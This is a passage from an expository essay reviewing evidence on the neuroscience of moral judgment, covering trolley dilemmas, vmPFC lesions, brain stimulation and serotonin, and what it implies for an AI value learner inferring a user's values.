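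When McGuire and colleagues removed the cases that almost nobody approved, the delay disappeared. People still took longer over personal cases than impersonal ones, whichever answer they gave. Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, accepted that the response times had never supported his theory and based it on other evidence, including the 2004 scans.

Greene also described a pattern in newer data that may explain why the delay is missing. People who often gave sacrificial answers gave them faster than they gave refusals, while people who seldom gave them were slower to do so. If that holds up, a five-second pause before a yes might be a sign of reluctance in one person but not in another, so a system would have to learn each user's habits before it could interpret the pause.

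### What else differed between the sets

In *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*, Greene (2010) argues that the flaw in the response-time data does not extend to the brain images. The two were measured separately, but with the same cases. The personal dilemmas still included murders of convenience like the architect's, and some of the extra brain activity they produced may have come from revulsion at a wicked plan. Berker reports that when five moral philosophers classified the cases, a majority of them saw a choice between a duty and a better outcome in only 15 of 41.

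The sets also differed in ways that had little to do with emotion. The personal cases were longer and more complicated than the impersonal ones. In one non-moral case, a farm worker chooses between a path that yields ten bushels of turnips and one that yields twenty. Berker estimates that 12 of the 20 non-moral cases have equally obvious answers, so comparing moral with non-moral cases partly means comparing hard questions with easy ones.

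The three conditions for a personal case also fail to identify the harms that people reject. In a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people sit on a giant turntable in a trolley's path. A bystander can push the turntable to move them out of the way, but it will then crush someone standing nearby. Kamm thinks the push is permissible, even though it meets all three conditions. Greene has since agreed that the conditions don't work, but argues that his theory doesn't need them, because it requires only that something about pushing the man off the footbridge provokes an aversion. That is a fair defence of the theory, and the 2004 comparison between answers doesn't depend on the conditions either. But the 2001 contrast does, and it is the evidence that footbridge-like cases engage emotion more.

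### From an active region to a feeling

Greene and colleagues called their three areas emotional because other experiments had found them active during emotion. This is reverse inference, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

P(E | A) = P(A | E) × P(E) / [P(A | E) × P(E) + P(A | not E) × P(not E)]

Suppose a brain region is active in 60% of tasks that engage emotion and 30% of other tasks, and that 10% of all tasks engage emotion. If the region is active during a task, the probability that the task engages emotion is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.27), or about 18%.

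The activity doubles the odds, whatever the starting point, because 60% is twice 30%. A researcher who starts with a 50% probability that the footbridge case is emotional ends up at 67%, but most of that confidence was there before the scan. Activity in a more selective region would be far more informative. If only 3% of other tasks activated the region, a starting probability of 10% would rise to 69%.

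The three areas are not selective in this way. *Neural correlates of moral judgments in first- and third-person perspectives* (Avram, Hennig-Fast and colleagues, 2014) summarises other work that links the posterior cingulate to thinking about oneself, and the region around the angular gyrus, which includes the TPJ, to thinking about other people's minds. In a personal case, the reader imagines doing something terrible to a particular person. This could easily provoke more thought about oneself and the victim than a case about a lost wallet, even if the emotion were the same.

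*Parsing the neural correlates of moral cognition* (Bzdok et al., 2012) supports the social interpretation. This meta-analysis pooled the brain locations reported in 247 experiments on moral judgment, empathy and reasoning about other minds, with 1,790 participants in all. The regions consistently active during moral decisions overlapped more with those for reasoning about minds than with those for empathy. There is therefore stronger evidence that this social network is involved than that parts of it are emotional, as Greene and colleagues labelled them. However, activity in this network, like activity in the TPJ alone, does not indicate whether a person approves.

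Moral judgments activate the medial frontal area even when the material is less emotional. Avram and colleagues discarded the most strongly emotional sentences and had 16 people judge the rest, such as "I am a cruel person because I have aggressive thoughts towards my child". Some sentences were in the first person and others were about "a person". Compared with non-moral sentences, the only area both kinds activated was the front of the medial prefrontal cortex. First-person sentences also activated the posterior cingulate and the TPJ, while third-person sentences activated visual areas and the hippocampus, which is important for memory.

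The participants also answered differently, judging 19% of the first-person statements to be right and 51% of the third-person ones. There were only eight sentences of each kind, so the wording of a few could explain some of this difference. Still, a value learner that had studied Lena's brain while she judged her own conduct could not safely apply what it learned to how she judges her colleague.

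### Answers that go against intuition

In Greene's cases, the sacrificial answer usually both favours the better outcome and seems counterintuitive to most people. Kahane, Wiech and colleagues (2012), in *The neural basis of intuitive and counterintuitive moral judgment*, separated these properties by adding cases in which the intuitive answer is to break a duty, for example by lying to prevent great harm.

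Eighteen judges gave their unreflective response to each case, and only cases on which at least 12 agreed were kept. Most of the judges favoured the duty in eight cases and the better outcome in ten. An answer can favour the duty or the better outcome, and can agree or disagree with most of the judges, so there are four kinds of answer.

| | Most people find it intuitive | Most people find it counterintuitive |
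|---|---|---|
| Favours the better outcome | Lying to prevent great harm | Pushing the man to save five |
| Keeps to the duty | Refusing to push him | Refusing to lie, whatever the harm |

Sixteen volunteers judged the cases in the scanner and rated how difficult each one was. They found counterintuitive answers harder, whether they broke a duty for the sake of the outcome or kept to one. But response times did not differ reliably between intuitive and counterintuitive answers, or between answers that favored the outcome and those that favored the duty.

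Brain activity mostly varied with the columns of the table. Counterintuitive answers were associated with more activity in the rostral (front) part of the anterior cingulate and in parts of the insula and the lower prefrontal cortex. Answers that kept to a duty were associated with more activity in the posterior cingulate and the right TPJ, while answers that favoured the better outcome had no significant activity of their own.

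Kahane and colleagues then tested whether brain activity differs between sacrificial answers and refusals because sacrificial answers favour the better outcome or because they are counterintuitive. When they compared sacrificial answers with decisions to lie, which also favour the better outcome but are intuitive, activity still differed in the rostral cingulate and the right lower prefrontal cortex. When they compared sacrificial answers with refusals to lie, which are equally counterintuitive, activity differed only in visual areas. Most of the activity that had seemed specific to utilitarian answers was apparently related to giving a counterintuitive answer.

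The dlPFC results fit dual-process theory poorly. The dlPFC was more active in cases where following duty is the intuitive answer than in cases where lying or breaking a promise is, whichever answer people gave. People also took longer on the first kind of case and found it harder, so difficulty may explain the activity. The direct comparison between sacrificial answers and refusals showed no difference in dlPFC activity. The 2004 study, which had more than twice as many participants, did find one, so the smaller experiment may have missed it.

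Kahane and colleagues also used a lenient statistical threshold. They set a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 for each small cube of brain and required at least five adjoining cubes to pass. Testing 50,000 cubes at that rate would produce about 50 false positives on average even if the conditions didn't differ anywhere, and the five-cube requirement removes many of these but not all. This problem is common in the field. Han and Park (2018), in *Using SPM 12's Second-Level Bayesian Inference Procedure for fMRI Analysis*, cite tests in which standard software produced false positives up to 70% of the time, though later researchers blamed one of the software's settings.

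For a value learner, the definition of "intuitive" is a bigger obstacle than the statistics. The 18 judges, not the people in the scanner, decided what was intuitive. A participant who found it obvious that one should push the man would be recorded as struggling against her intuitions. Still, if cingulate activity does reflect such a struggle, it could show that a verdict was hard to give, which a thumbs-up button doesn't record. It would not show which side the person chose, because reluctantly pushing the man and reluctantly refusing to lie both count as counterintuitive.

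Participants who favoured the better outcome when it required serious harm were no more likely than others to favour it when it required a lie. The correlation was −0.14, but with only 16 participants, a moderate link in either direction is still possible. The experiment therefore doesn't support treating a sacrificial answer as a sign of a general concern for outcomes.

### Feelings, outcomes and an overall value

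To study how the brain weighs one consideration against another, researchers vary the considerations by degrees and look for regions whose activity rises and falls with them. Comparing brain activity between sets of cases can't show this weighing.

Shenhav and Greene (2010), in *Moral Judgments Recruit Domain-General Valuation Mechanisms*, asked people how acceptable it was to sacrifice one life to save a group. They varied the size of the group and the probability that its members would die if nobody acted. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of lives at stake, so ten people who each face a 50% risk count the same as five who face certain death. Activity in the vmPFC and in the ventral striatum, a deep region involved in reward, tracked this expected value. Activity in the right anterior insula tracked the probability alone. Studies of gambling and buying had found similar patterns,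 and Shenhav and Greene concluded that life-and-death judgments draw on the same brain mechanisms people use to pursue their own material interests.

That experiment varied only the outcomes. In *Integrative Moral Judgment*, Shenhav and Greene (2014) studied the role of feeling by asking participants three questions about dilemmas: which option feels worse, which does the most good, and which is more acceptable overall. Activity in the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe that responds strongly to threat, tracked how bad the harmful action felt. The vmPFC was more active for the overall judgment than for either narrower question.

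In *Emotional and Utilitarian Appraisals of Moral Dilemmas*, Hutcherson and colleagues (2015) had people rate individual actions for how they felt about them and how much good or harm the actions would do. The participants then judged dilemmas built from the same actions. Emotional ratings correlated with activity in the anterior cingulate, insula and superior temporal gyrus, while outcome ratings correlated with activity in the TPJ and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. Overall moral value correlated with activity towards the front of the vmPFC.

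The two groups agree about where the brain combines feeling and outcome, though they disagree about where it registers the feeling. The agreement is more useful for a value learner, and it fits the integration account, in which the vmPFC represents the overall value V(a). But the vmPFC may not combine them neutrally, since injury to it tends to push verdicts in one direction.

The 2014 result also suggests a difficulty for implicit feedback, because the vmPFC responded differently to the same kind of dilemma depending on which question people were answering. When Lena reads a chatbot's reply, no experimenter has set her a question. She may be considering whether her colleague acted rightly, how unpleasant the situation was, or whether the reply is useful to her, and a recording of her vmPFC would not show which of these values the system had measured.

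### Moral and perceptual choices on the same material

If moral choices rely on general decision-making processes, they should produce brain activity similar to that of other choices of similar difficulty. Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Moral and perceptual conflict processing*, tested this by having people in a scanner alternate between moral and perceptual choices about identical stimuli. Differences in what participants saw therefore could not explain differences in their brain activity, as they could in the comparison between lifeboats and turnips.

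The researchers fitted both kinds of choice with a sequential sampling model. Such models treat a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. In a simple version, the total x changes in each short interval Δt according to:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + v·Δt + noise

The person chooses one option when x reaches an upper limit a, and the other when it reaches −a. The drift rate v is the average strength of the evidence, and it is close to zero when the options are almost equally good. Without noise, a limit of 1 and a drift of 0.5 per second produce a decision in 2 seconds, while a drift of 0.2 takes 5 seconds. Close calls are therefore slow, and noise makes them inconsistent. Under this model, people might answer slowly in the personal dilemmas because the considerations are nearly balanced, rather than because a reasoning process has to overcome an emotional one.

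One such model fitted both the moral and the perceptual choices well, so Zhu and colleagues could measure the conflict between the options in the same way for both. The two kinds of conflict produced different patterns of brain activity. In some areas, including the TPJ, activity rose with conflict in one kind of choice and fell in the other.

Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence against a neural common currency, the idea that moral decisions rely on the same circuits as decisions in general. They favour the social brain hypothesis, which holds that the pressures of living in groups shaped distinct neural processes for morality. Greene has long held a view closer to the opposite. Greene and Haidt (2002) argued in *How (and where) does moral judgment work?* that no brain area is devoted to moral judgment. In *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, Greene describes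 the brain's core systems for value, control, imagining distant events and representing minds as working together on problems that people call moral for reasons unrelated to neuroscience.

The new results are consistent with the claim that no brain area is devoted to morality, since the TPJ also responded to perceptual conflict. They do count against the idea that a moral choice is an ordinary choice about an unusual subject. They bear less directly on whether the vmPFC uses a common scale of value. Conflict depends on how close two options are, not on how good each one is, so two very good options can conflict as sharply as two terrible ones. A perceptual choice also has a correct answer, which makes it a poor substitute for a choice between goods. The brain could value money, food and rescued strangers on one scale and still handle moral conflict differently from other conflict. A stricter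 test of the common scale would compare moral choices with choices about money or food, again using identical stimuli.

The finding means that engineers cannot calibrate a brain-reading system on a user's TPJ activity during quick, harmless perceptual tasks and then rely on the same signal to detect when she finds a moral question difficult. The system would mistake her hardest moral choices for her easiest.

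## Evidence from brain injury, stimulation and drugs

A scan can show that a region becomes more active while someone considers pushing a man off a footbridge, but not whether that activity helps to produce the verdict. The person might judge the push wrong first and feel horror as a result. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tried to separate these possibilities by testing people with damage to the vmPFC, who have lost much of the feeling. Some of their verdicts should differ from other people's if feeling helps to produce the verdict, but not if it only follows.

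### The limits of learning from injuries

Brain injuries are crude experiments because researchers can't choose where the damage occurs. Most patients in this research had either a burst aneurysm on a small artery between the frontal lobes or an operation to remove a tumour. The damage rarely stays within one region, and it can cut fibres that pass through the damaged area to connect other regions. The vmPFC also has no fixed borders, so two patients with "vmPFC damage" may have lost different tissue, a limitation that Schneider and Koenigs (2017) discuss in their review.

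The brain also adapts after an injury. The nine patients in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* (Young, Bechara and colleagues, 2010) had lived with their injuries for 3 to 34 years, so an unusual moral judgment might result from the damage itself or from habits a patient developed over years of coping with it.

Most of these studies include a second comparison group, people with damage elsewhere in the brain, to rule out effects of brain injury in general. The main vmPFC studies have only six to eleven patients each, a limitation that comparison groups cannot fix. Groups that small can reveal a large average difference, but they provide little information about how much patients differ from one another.

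### More sacrificial answers

Koenigs and colleagues tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) on both sides of the brain, 12 patients with brain damage that spared the main regions for emotion, and 12 healthy people. The six vmPFC patients had largely intact intelligence but weak bodily responses to emotionally charged pictures, and their families described serious losses of empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Each participant answered 50 questions of the form "Would you … in order to …?"

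The groups differed on 13 difficult personal cases, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people, but not significantly on the non-moral cases or on impersonal moral cases such as the switch. In these personal cases, the odds of a vmPFC patient accepting the harm were 4.7 times those of a healthy participant and 5.4 times those of a patient with other damage. Odds are the chance of accepting divided by the chance of refusing, so a ratio of 4.7 would raise an acceptance rate of 20% to 54%. With so few patients, the difference from the healthy group was only just statistically significant.

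The other eight personal cases had no competing benefit to others. In one, a parent abandons a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. Every vmPFC patient rejected all eight actions, although healthy people rated them as no less emotional than the 13 difficult cases. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they still knew. A rule against harming people is enough to reject abandoning the baby, but in the smothering case it conflicts with a rule in favour of saving more lives, and the patients lacked the feeling that usually leads people to refuse.

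The patients accepted the harm more often in all 13 difficult cases, which suggests that the vmPFC supplies or passes on an aversion to harm rather than only computing an overall value.

*Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues, 2007) found the same shift in 7 patients compared with 12 healthy people, and the patients also approved of personal violations faster. *Harming Kin to Save Strangers* (Thomas, Croft and Tranel, 2011) extended the result to indirect harm, including cases in which the participant harms a relative to save a group of strangers. Patients accepted more of these sacrifices too, whether the participant or somebody else caused the harm. Because the harm was indirect, an aversion to using bodily force can't explain the difference. Thomas and colleagues argue that the vmPFC matters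 when a person would normally anticipate guilt or remorse.

These findings are less independent than they look. Laboratories in Iowa and northern Italy produced most of them, and because suitable patients are rare, the same people may have taken part in several studies.

### Arousal before the answer

None of these studies measured what patients felt while considering the dilemmas. Moretto, Làdavas and colleagues (2010), in *A psychophysiological investigation of moral judgment after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, recorded skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes the fingertips sweat slightly. They compared 8 patients with vmPFC damage, 7 with damage outside the frontal lobes and 18 healthy people. The groups again differed in their answers to the personal dilemmas.

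| Proposed actions accepted | Personal | Impersonal | Non-moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| vmPFC damage | 59% | 53% | 57% |
| Damage outside the frontal lobes | 30% | 57% | 51% |
| No damage | 32% | 51% | 52% |

In both comparison groups, skin conductance rose more before people accepted a personal harm than before they refused one. The vmPFC patients showed no such difference. Moretto and colleagues conclude that the vmPFC helps people anticipate how they would feel about causing the harm, and that this anticipation normally deters them.

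A value learner that treated arousal as disapproval would therefore make mistakes even with healthy users, because their arousal was highest just before they said yes. Reversing the rule would not fix this. The more a healthy participant's arousal before saying yes exceeded their arousal before saying no, the less often they said yes (a correlation of −0.64). Participants who frequently said yes tended to show more arousal before saying no. Arousal may mark the answer that goes against a person's habit, as slow responses seemed to in Greene's later data.

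The comparison also has the weakness that McGuire and colleagues found in the 2001 response times, because five of the 15 personal cases were easy ones that almost everybody refuses. Skin conductance can rise with mental effort as well as dread, so some of the extra arousal before a yes may come from the difficulty of the case.

People with more psychopathic traits tend to accept more sacrifices in moral dilemmas. The 2020 study *Somatic Marker Production Deficits Do Not Explain the Relationship between Psychopathic Traits…* found that weaker bodily signals did not account for this link.

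### Whether the patients are utilitarian

Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel objected in 2008 that nobody had shown that the patients' answers were utilitarian. A utilitarian accepts the push out of equal concern for everyone affected, but other people might accept it because the man's death doesn't trouble them. Kahane and Shackel also considered the test cases a poor measure because many did not set a duty against a better outcome. Koenigs and colleagues replied by reanalyzing only the cases that moral philosophers had classified as posing that choice, and the patients still accepted more of the harms.

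The reply addresses the complaint about the cases but not the one about motives. *Cold or calculating?* describes two competing views of people who would push the man, that they feel less than others or that they reason more. The injury studies give good evidence that a loss of feeling is enough to make people say they would push him, but no evidence that the patients reason more than other people or care more about the five.

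The way patients with vmPFC damage behave with money makes it even less likely that they have a general concern for outcomes. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. These patients reject unfair offers more often than other people do, which leaves both players poorer. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple change in emotional responsiveness can't explain both this result and the patients' answers to moral dilemmas. It adds that the game involves real money, while the dilemmas have no consequences. Scientific American's *When morality is hard to like* also argues against general emotional blunting.

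Koenigs and colleagues reasonably suggest that their patients lose compassion and guilt but anger quickly when provoked, for example by an insulting offer. If so, a single measure of "emotion" would mislead a value learner, because the same person could have too little compassion and guilt to protect strangers and be too ready to punish them in anger.

The age at injury also matters. People whose vmPFC is damaged in adulthood keep the moral rules they learned as children. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) reports that researchers who studied childhood damage to the region concluded that people need it to acquire moral competence. An emotional response may therefore have helped form a moral judgment that an adult can later make without it.

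### Failed attempts to harm

Dilemmas combine a bad act with a good result, so they can't show whether patients neglect the agent's intention or the victim's death. Young and colleagues varied intention and outcome separately, in stories like the one about the white powder in the coffee. Nine patients with vmPFC damage, seven with other damage and eight healthy people rated each action from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible).

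The vmPFC patients gave normal ratings to harmless acts, accidents and successful attempts to harm. They judged failed attempts more leniently than either comparison group did, by roughly two standard deviations. All nine patients rated failed attempts as more permissible than accidents. The comparison groups tended to rate accidents as more permissible, but the difference was not significant.

The patients still rated failed attempts as worse than acts with no bad intention, so they had not simply missed the intention. Young and colleagues think the patients understood the plan but did not react to it. Earlier work had found that such patients respond fairly normally to a loss in front of them but poorly to an event they have to infer or imagine. A murder attempt that harms nobody is bad only because of the intention, which the observer has to infer. The review *Comparing and Contrasting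 the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports abnormal judgments of accidents too, so the problem may extend beyond failed attempts.

More recent work suggests that normal emotion can also distort how people judge intentions. Starita, Degni and colleagues (2025), in *Lesion to the vmPFC abolishes intentionality (mis)attribution in the Knobe effect*, studied a bias that the philosopher Joshua Knobe discovered. When a company director starts a programme for profit and it harms the environment as a side effect, most people say the harm was intentional, but when the side effect helps the environment, they usually say the help was unintentional. Starita and colleagues gave 20 such stories to 11 patients with vmPFC damage and 23 healthy people.

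On a scale from 0 to 10, healthy people rated harmful side effects 8.7 for intentionality and helpful ones 6.2. The patients rated them 7.0 and 6.3, which was not a significant difference. The side effects were unintended in both versions, so the patients' similar ratings fit the facts better. A value learner that used the normal reaction as evidence of how a person understood the story would inherit the healthy group's bias.

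The patients did not rate the harmful side effects as significantly more acceptable than healthy people did, but they distinguished less between mild and severe harms. Healthy people gave mild harms, such as a ruined reputation, an average moral acceptability rating of 2.8, and severe ones, such as the death of babies, 1.2. The patients gave 2.9 and 2.5. This finding fits better than the dilemma results with the idea that the vmPFC represents how good or bad something is, and the region may well have both functions.

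Starita and colleagues also counted brief jumps in skin conductance while people read. Across patients and healthy people combined, those who had more jumps judged the severe harms more harshly (correlation −0.36). The skin signal therefore accounted for about 13% of the variation in ratings. The lenient statistical test and the pooling of the two groups may have inflated this figure. Even if it is accurate, the signal is far too weak to predict one person's judgment.

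### Damage that has the opposite effect

Damage to two structures near the vmPFC has the opposite effect to vmPFC damage, making sacrificial answers less common. This suggests that the vmPFC findings don't simply reflect a general disturbance of the brain's systems for emotion or memory.

McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, tested patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. The patients accepted killing someone to save others less often than comparison participants did, and their skin responses were stronger. The hippocampus helps people imagine scenes, so the patients may not have been able to picture the rescue vividly enough to offset their horror at the killing.

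In *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgment after basolateral amygdala damage* (2022), Jack van Honk and colleagues studied five people with damage to the basolateral amygdala, the part that receives most of the amygdala's input from the cortex. Healthy people often chose to sacrifice one person to save many, but these five refused even when thousands of lives were at stake. This is hard to explain if the amygdala is a source of the alarm that opposes pushing, as many researchers think, because losing part of it should then make pushing easier.

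Van Honk and colleagues interpret the result by distinguishing the stored values of acts from the foreseen values of outcomes. Research on rodents suggests that the basolateral amygdala helps an animal use the current value of an outcome when it chooses an action. Without it, the model-based value of saving thousands would have little influence, and the stored aversion to killing would determine the choice. Five people with a rare disease are a small basis for a theory, and their damage may date from early in life. But the finding undermines the simple idea that people with less emotional circuitry are more willing to sacrifice one person to save others. It also supports Cushman's point that people need feeling to care about the five who would be saved.

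Dementia studies can include larger groups than studies of focal injuries, but the damage is less precise. Patients with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, which erodes personality and social conduct, also tend to give more sacrificial answers. *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* reports that these answers were associated with less grey matter in the vmPFC, even though the patients had lost more tissue in the front of the temporal lobes. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists similar findings after traumatic injury to the frontal lobes and attributes them to reduced empathy for the victim. Because dementia also affects judgment and language, the dementia findings support the evidence from focal injuries but could not replace it.

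### Changing a healthy brain for a few minutes

Stimulation avoids some of these problems because researchers can test healthy people with and without it, before the brain has time to reorganise. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil against the scalp sends brief magnetic pulses that disturb activity in the cortex below. Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a weak current between electrodes on the head, which makes neurons slightly more or less likely to fire. Neither method reaches deep structures well.

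In 2010, Liane Young, Joan Camprodon and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the right TPJ. In two small experiments, participants judged failed attempts to harm as more permissible after these pulses than after pulses to a nearby control site. The vmPFC patients were similarly lenient, but probably for a different reason. The pulses seem to reduce how much the agent's beliefs influence the judgment, whereas the patients could represent those beliefs but were not moved by them.

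Later experiments have consistently found that the TPJ matters, but their results differ on how. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, placed one electrode over each TPJ. According to the review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, current in one direction reduced blame for failed attempts, and current in the other direction increased blame for successful harm. Because each arrangement excited one side and inhibited the other, the results don't show which side was responsible. The electrodes were also about six centimetres across, much larger than the region of interest.

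Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, note that stimulation shifted judgments of failed attempts in some studies and of accidents in others. They suggest that the right temporo-parietal junction contributes to moral judgment in more than one way, and that the study design affects which contribution shows up. Obeso, Moisa and colleagues (2018), in *A causal role for right temporo-parietal junction in signaling moral conflict*, identified another possible role by studying decisions about giving to charity. They asked people to trade moral values against money and concluded that the region signals conflict between the two. Reduced activity there could therefore mean that someone has ignored another person's intention or faces an easy choice.

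The dlPFC results fit dual-process theory more easily. Jeurissen, Sack and colleagues (2014), in *TMS affects moral judgment, showing the role of DLPFC and TPJ*, delivered three pulses at one of four moments during each decision. At 2.5 seconds into the decision, disrupting the right dlPFC reduced sacrificial answers to personal dilemmas, and disrupting the right TPJ reduced them for impersonal dilemmas. Two regions, four moments and two kinds of dilemma allow 16 comparisons, so effects at a single moment need replication before anyone relies on the timing. *tDCS Over DLPFC Leads to Less Utilitarian Response in Moral-Personal Judgment* gives the dlPFC result some support using a different technique.

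Stimulating the medial prefrontal cortex can change feeling and judgment together. In *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of the Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, Yuan, Tabarak and colleagues (2017) had 64 people rate pictures of moral violations before and after stimulation. The excitatory current increased both emotional arousal and what the researchers call the sense of morality. The electrode sat over the front of the forehead, some way above the tissue that the patients with vmPFC damage had lost, so this effect may not be the reverse of theirs.

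### Serotonin and harm

Drugs act across the whole brain, so they reveal more about chemical systems than about regions. In 2010, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, a common antidepressant that leaves more serotonin available between neurons. The volunteers became more likely to call harmful actions forbidden, but only in emotionally vivid personal cases. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Neither a placebo nor a drug that acts mainly on noradrenaline, another chemical messenger, had these effects.

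Volunteers whose serotonin was raised by a drug accepted less harm in the dilemmas and rejected fewer offers in the game, the opposite of what happens after vmPFC damage. Crockett's explanation is that serotonin makes people more averse to harming others, and rejecting an offer harms the proposer by taking money from them. The effects were strongest in the volunteers with the most empathy, so the same dose could change two people's judgments by different amounts.

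Crockett and a different team later tested the idea with real electric shocks. People on citalopram gave up nearly twice as much money to prevent each shock to someone else as people on a placebo did. This supports the harm-aversion account, although it is not a direct replication with dilemmas. The drug also made people pay more to avoid shocks to themselves, which suggests that it changes how bad harm seems in general.

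A value learner would have trouble distinguishing a drug's effect on moral judgment from a change in values. Suppose Lena starts taking an antidepressant and reacts more strongly to stories of people getting hurt. Her verdicts might shift as well. Her reactions and verdicts would then agree, which would give the system good reason to update its model of her values, but it couldn't tell whether she had changed her mind about harm or was only responding to the drug. The effects of a single dose may also differ from those of months of treatment.

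### Acquired sociopathy

Neurologists have long known that damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes can change a person's character while leaving intelligence intact. Schneider and Koenigs describe cases, published by Blumer and Benson in 1975, of patients who became apathetic, irritable and brash and made ruinous decisions, yet did well on standard tests. Many patients with this condition, which later researchers called acquired sociopathy, can still explain what a decent person would do.

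In *Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?* (2003), the philosopher Adina Roskies cited patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as evidence against motive internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must have at least some motivation to do it. She argued that these patients' moral judgments are ordinary and sincere. Yet the patients lack the skin responses that normally accompany such judgments, and they often fail to act on them. If the missing responses reflect missing motivation, a person can make a moral judgment without any motivation to follow it.

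The philosopher Michael Cholbi resisted the argument by proposing that the patients' failure to act gives us a reason to doubt that they hold the moral beliefs they express. Roskies replied that the patients learned moral language before their injuries and still use it competently, so doubting that they hold these beliefs merely to save internalism begs the question. Her reply is persuasive for plain cases such as theft, but less so for failed murder attempts, where the patients' verdicts are themselves unusual.

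Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine questioned the evidence instead. Patients usually judge hypothetical cases in a laboratory, while internalism concerns what a person thinks she herself ought to do now. A patient might know that people should keep promises and still fail to conclude, when the moment comes, that she must keep this one. Patients also make poor decisions about their own money and careers, so the trouble may lie in decision-making generally. A missing skin response is also weak evidence that someone has no motivation. Starita and colleagues' patients had some responses, though fewer than healthy people, and for severe harms the difference was not statistically significant.

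If a patient sincerely condemns a fraud while her body barely reacts, a system that reads only the reaction will conclude that she doesn't mind fraud. On Roskies's view, the system is wrong about what she believes. Cholbi's view treats the weak reaction as a reason to doubt her words, but the reaction doesn't show what she believes instead. On either view, the system would do better to ask her and to treat the weak reaction as possible evidence about whether she will act on her answer.

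## Behavioural tests of what dilemma answers reveal

Asking people for verdicts helps a value learner only if engineers know what the verdicts measure. To read moral judgments from the brain, engineers would train a decoder, a statistical model that predicts a mental state or response from a pattern of brain activity. A decoder needs labelled examples, and answers to sacrificial dilemmas are the obvious labels. A perfect decoder trained on these answers could predict whether Lena would agree to push the man off the footbridge, but engineers would learn no more about her values from the prediction than from her answer.

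### Distraction and time pressure

Dual-process theory predicts that distraction interferes with sacrificial answers. To test this, Greene and colleagues (2008) showed participants dilemmas while a stream of digits ran across the screen. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the theory, explains that some participants only judged the dilemmas, while others also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. The extra task slowed sacrificial answers but not refusals, which fits the theory. However, it did not make sacrificial answers less common.

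Suter and Hertwig (2011) found that people given seconds to respond gave fewer sacrificial answers to the hardest personal dilemmas than people given minutes. The reason may have little to do with morality. If hurried people tend to say no to any difficult proposal, they will appear to favour duty, because in most dilemmas "no" means both refusing to harm someone and doing nothing. *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* raises this possibility after an experiment in which people answered faster, not slower, when duty and outcome conflicted.

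Larger experiments have mostly failed to find an effect. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, 543 people answered under time pressure and 559 after a delay. The hurried group gave sacrificial answers 48.6% of the time and the delayed group 45.3%. This difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the one Suter and Hertwig found. Another experiment with 311 people found no significant effect of distraction. *Pulling the lever in a hurry* also found no effect of an eight-second limit, but with only 53 participants it could have missed a moderate one. Rehren's 2024 meta-analysis pooled the published experiments and found a small overall effect in the direction the theory predicts, but it was not statistically significant, even for personal dilemmas.

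In these results, hurried answers seem to differ little from unhurried ones, which is fairly good news for anyone collecting labels. But it also means that engineers can't treat a sacrificial answer as evidence of careful thought.

### A first answer and a considered one

Bago and De Neys (2019) asked people to answer each dilemma twice. For the first answer, participants had a short deadline and had to keep a pattern of dots in memory, which left them little capacity for reasoning. For the second, they could take as long as they liked. Most of those who finally accepted the sacrifice had accepted it the first time, and few people switched from refusing to accepting. Many should have switched if sacrificial answers come from overruling an initial objection.

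Bago and De Neys concluded that saving more lives can be as intuitive as refusing to kill. *The Dual Process model* describes a revised dual-process theory that fits this conclusion. In this theory, a person can have several intuitions at once, and deliberation is most likely to overturn the strongest one when another is almost as strong.

The method cannot rule out all reasoning before the first answer, because people can think while they read. But the result suggests that an early brain signal might often predict the final answer, as Haidt would expect, even when that answer is sacrificial. The final answer may still differ from the person's considered moral view, because participants had no new facts or arguments to consider and nobody disagreed with them. Lena, by contrast, changed her mind about her colleague over a week.

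### Sacrificial answers and concern for strangers

In *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (2015), Kahane, Everett and colleagues tested whether people who give sacrificial answers have the equal concern for everyone that utilitarianism requires. The measures included willingness to donate to people in poor countries, refusal to favour compatriots over distant strangers, and identification with humanity. According to *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018), by an overlapping team, people who accepted more sacrifices did not score higher on these measures, and sometimes scored lower.

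In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, Kahane notes that ordinary people accept a sacrifice more readily when they also benefit from it. Their answers also depend on whether the people involved are compatriots or foreigners, relatives or strangers. Someone who gave everyone equal weight would ignore these differences.

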